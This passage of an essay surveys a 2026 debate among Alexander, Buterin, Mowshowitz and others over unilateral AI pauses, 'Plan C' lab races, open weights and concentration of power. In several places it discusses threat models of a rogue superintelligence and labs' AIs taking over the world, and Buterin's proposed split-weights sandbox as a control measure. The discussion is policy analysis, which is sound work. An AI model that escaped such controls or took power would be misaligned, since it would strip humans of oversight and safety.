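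Mowshowitz agreed that people have to plan for a world without a global pause, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C, since people who leave the big labs and raise the alarm do get attention. He also thought the practical gap between the two positions was smaller than it looked.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a more specific objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), arguing that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. A company could stop training stronger models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody else followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. In the example above, the leader would lose at most two months of its lead in a two-month trial,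 and it would spend those months on safety work.

Alexander might answer that a company could get the same benefit by promising to pause if others do. Irving thinks such a promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because someone would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether competitors had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that stops first gives everyone something definite to respond to.

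Alexander also received unexpected support from the economics blogger Nicholas Decker. Decker's post against SURA, *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), opened with an advertisement for Mechanize, the company working to automate all labour, and a promise that his views were independent of his sponsor. He argued that being careful costs money, since a company has to monitor its training runs closely and delay when something looks risky. To afford this, he wrote, it needs a lead over its rivals and "some degree of market power".

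That clearly states what Plan C requires, and it is nearly the opposite of what both camps say about concentrated power. Accelerationists usually argue that competition keeps companies honest, but Decker argues that it makes them reckless, so a company is safer when it has partly escaped competition. The economic argument is sound but incomplete, because a company with market power can also spend the extra money on dividends or on developing AI faster.

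### Buterin's objection

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on November 28, is unhappy in tone. Buterin has counted Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens, and he says he has only medium confidence in any of his own conclusions.

Buterin considers two views of the future. If AI is going to be about as important as the industrial revolution, he argues, it matters so much for prosperity that it should belong to all humanity, and a small group in one country shouldn't decide who gets it. If superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, the natural reaction to the companies building it is to ask, "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" Verdon used the same insult in 2023 for the effective altruists who wanted AI to slow down, while Buterin asks the question about people who share their fears and are building superintelligence anyway.

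Buterin compares Alexander's Plan C with a tweet from the American technology entrepreneur Suhail, which he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". Alexander's version is thoughtful and reluctant, but Buterin argues that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing", because supporters of either plan would argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that their own side, being the good guys, should therefore build it first.

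Buterin bases the argument on a post from the 2010s in which Alexander divided the ways of winning a dispute into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, while honest argument is asymmetric because it works better for whoever has the evidence. Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon, since getting to superintelligence first works just as well for a company that wrongly believes it is virtuous.

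Buterin thinks such mistakes are common. His example is the fight over how large Bitcoin's blocks of transactions should be, in which both sides had good ideals and sincere followers. If most conflicts are like that, a group that shows its opponents no mercy because it is sure it is right may be destroying something equally worthwhile. He concludes that people should act in ways that would still improve the world if everyone did the same.

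Plan C fails that test badly. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argues that if several labs adopted it, each could see the others' faster development or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would end up racing one another while all claiming to protect the public. The pressure to stay ahead would encourage labs to be secretive and to trust fewer and fewer people.

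Twice already, people worried about a reckless or overly powerful leader in AI have responded by creating another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI reportedly because they didn't trust its leaders on safety. Plan C depends on companies with this history trusting one another when they have the most to gain from defecting.

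Buterin goes too far in calling the two plans equivalent, because the intentions behind them differ. A jingoist wants his country to win and stay on top, while Alexander would much rather have a worldwide pause and wants the winners to stop at the edge. Those intentions could produce very different worlds, but nobody outside the company can tell them apart until it reaches the edge. To an official in Beijing, an American lab following Plan C looks exactly like one trying to dominate China, and the sensible response to either is to race harder. A company could make the difference visible by announcing beforehand which results would make it stop, letting outsiders check, and giving foreigners an enforceable claim on the benefits. Without such commitments, the plan will look to everyone it leaves out the way Buterin describes it.

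Buterin also argues that the leading labs' sharing plans could mainly benefit citizens of the labs' own countries and give most of the world no legally binding claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

Buterin's objection does not depend on the companies having bad motives. In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) had answered people who think that AI companies talk about extinction to win favourable regulation. Alexander pointed out that several of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a good reply to the charge of lying, but Buterin's objection may apply even better to companies whose leaders are sincere, since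 sincere people are more willing to break rules for the sake of humanity.

He blames a change of culture in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he says AI thinkers used to look for arrangements that a very large coalition could accept and now ask which small group should win. He thinks this shift produced both the crude nationalism of the tweet and the refined version in Alexander's post.

### What Buterin would do instead

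His first alternative is d/acc, which would spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He sympathises with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere, because free models reduce the closed labs' lead and give defenders models they can use. American labs accuse some of these developers of "distillation attacks", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Buterin finds the label hard to take seriously.

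In his essay, he also considers how he would pursue safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more worried about open weights. EconoTimes reports that one of his suggestions, a "transparent sandbox", would physically split a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) among several jurisdictions. If three countries each held a third of the weights, none could run the model alone and any of them could stop it.

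Open weights spread power by giving everyone a complete copy of the model, so nobody can stop anyone else from using it. The sandbox instead splits the weights among holders who can each veto the model's use. That is safer if the model might go rogue, but it has the same weakness as Buterin's pause button, since a country could withhold its share to get something unrelated. It also wouldn't stop a company from training a separate model in secret.

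Buterin lists SURA as one option for people who already work at a frontier lab and think it is dangerous, along with leaving quietly or moving to work with a purely social benefit. His position is milder than the moral obligation Alexander attacks.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied to Buterin on X within days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply, in which Alexander says he favours win-win bargaining, so his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people who have tried hard for a bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender.

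He offers four comparisons. He votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out mid-race. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone. And he thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because he doesn't want to leave the public square to bad people.

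Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied with his own comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity, and the second wants them only to get ahead of the first.

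Several of these comparisons assume what their author needs to prove. In Alexander's, nobody can make both sides stop, so the only choice is which one wins. Pace's Mexican and nuclear examples include a government strong enough to deal with both sides, so it doesn't have to pick one. His other two, about a deadly social network and a company that starts building a doomsday device, concern only whether one person should take part or condemn both sides. No analogy can settle the real question of whether anyone could stop the whole AI race.

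Alexander's examples also leave out the danger that worries his critics most, which is that a careful company could build a superintelligence, get alignment slightly wrong and kill everyone, whatever its competitors do. Ukraine's army doesn't risk killing all Ukrainians by firing its own guns, and better organisation doesn't make the Democrats' campaign more likely to end democracy. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but a country can keep them without firing them, while Plan C ends with releasing the AI.

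It is also unclear who would be in charge after that release. The AI would need a great deal of power to hold off the careless systems that came after it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks how far the plans of Anthropic and the other labs amount to their AIs taking over the world for the right reasons. He thinks most of the labs' leaders don't want that outcome but have no better plan, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

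Anthropic's recent conduct fits neither SURA nor a pure version of Plan C. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that a second essay by Amodei lists five things that legislation should include and steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. The company is still releasing stronger models.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that binds everyone, and Buterin designed one in 2025. They disagree more about what to do if that fails, since Alexander would trust the most careful companies and Buterin would trust a broad group of people.

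### Why the same fear leads to different remedies

Every plan that takes control of AI from one party gives some of it to another. People choose the plan that weakens whoever they fear most, and accept that it strengthens someone else.

| | Most feared holder of power | Remedy | Who gains from the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Governments, and any lab far ahead of the rest | A right to own computing power, open models, several equal competitors | Anyone with enough hardware, including criminals |
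| Buterin | Any single controller, human or machine | Shared defences, open models, control split between countries | Many groups, some of which could block the others |
| Alexander | A rogue AI | A global pause or, failing that, a lead for careful companies | Governments or, failing that, a few companies |
| Mowshowitz | A superintelligence, whoever builds it | Not building one | The governments that enforce the ban |

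Suppose a lab trains a model that could shut down a country's power grid. Verdon would want competitors to catch up quickly, so that nobody has a monopoly and officials have no single lab to seize. Buterin would want engineers in many countries to use the model to protect their own grids. Alexander would hope the lab was careful and want it to use its lead to study the model. Mowshowitz would see the model as a sign that everyone should have stopped earlier. Each could truthfully say he was trying to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but would think at least one of the others was causing it.

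They also judge the holders by different evidence, so both sides can keep finding proof that they were right. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June is a strong argument for someone who fears officials, but it isn't evidence of whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Someone who fears rogue AI can draw a strong argument from a failed alignment experiment, but that failure is no reason to trust a regulator.

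Better knowledge about alignment could change this. If researchers learned how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its owner wants, Alexander's main fear would shrink and the owner would become the chief danger, which is roughly what Buterin and Verdon already believe. If they found strong evidence that nobody can do it, then spreading the technology would only create more ways to lose control, and Verdon's remedy would be the worst of the four. Plan C wouldn't be much better, since it relies on solving the problem during a pause that may last a few months.
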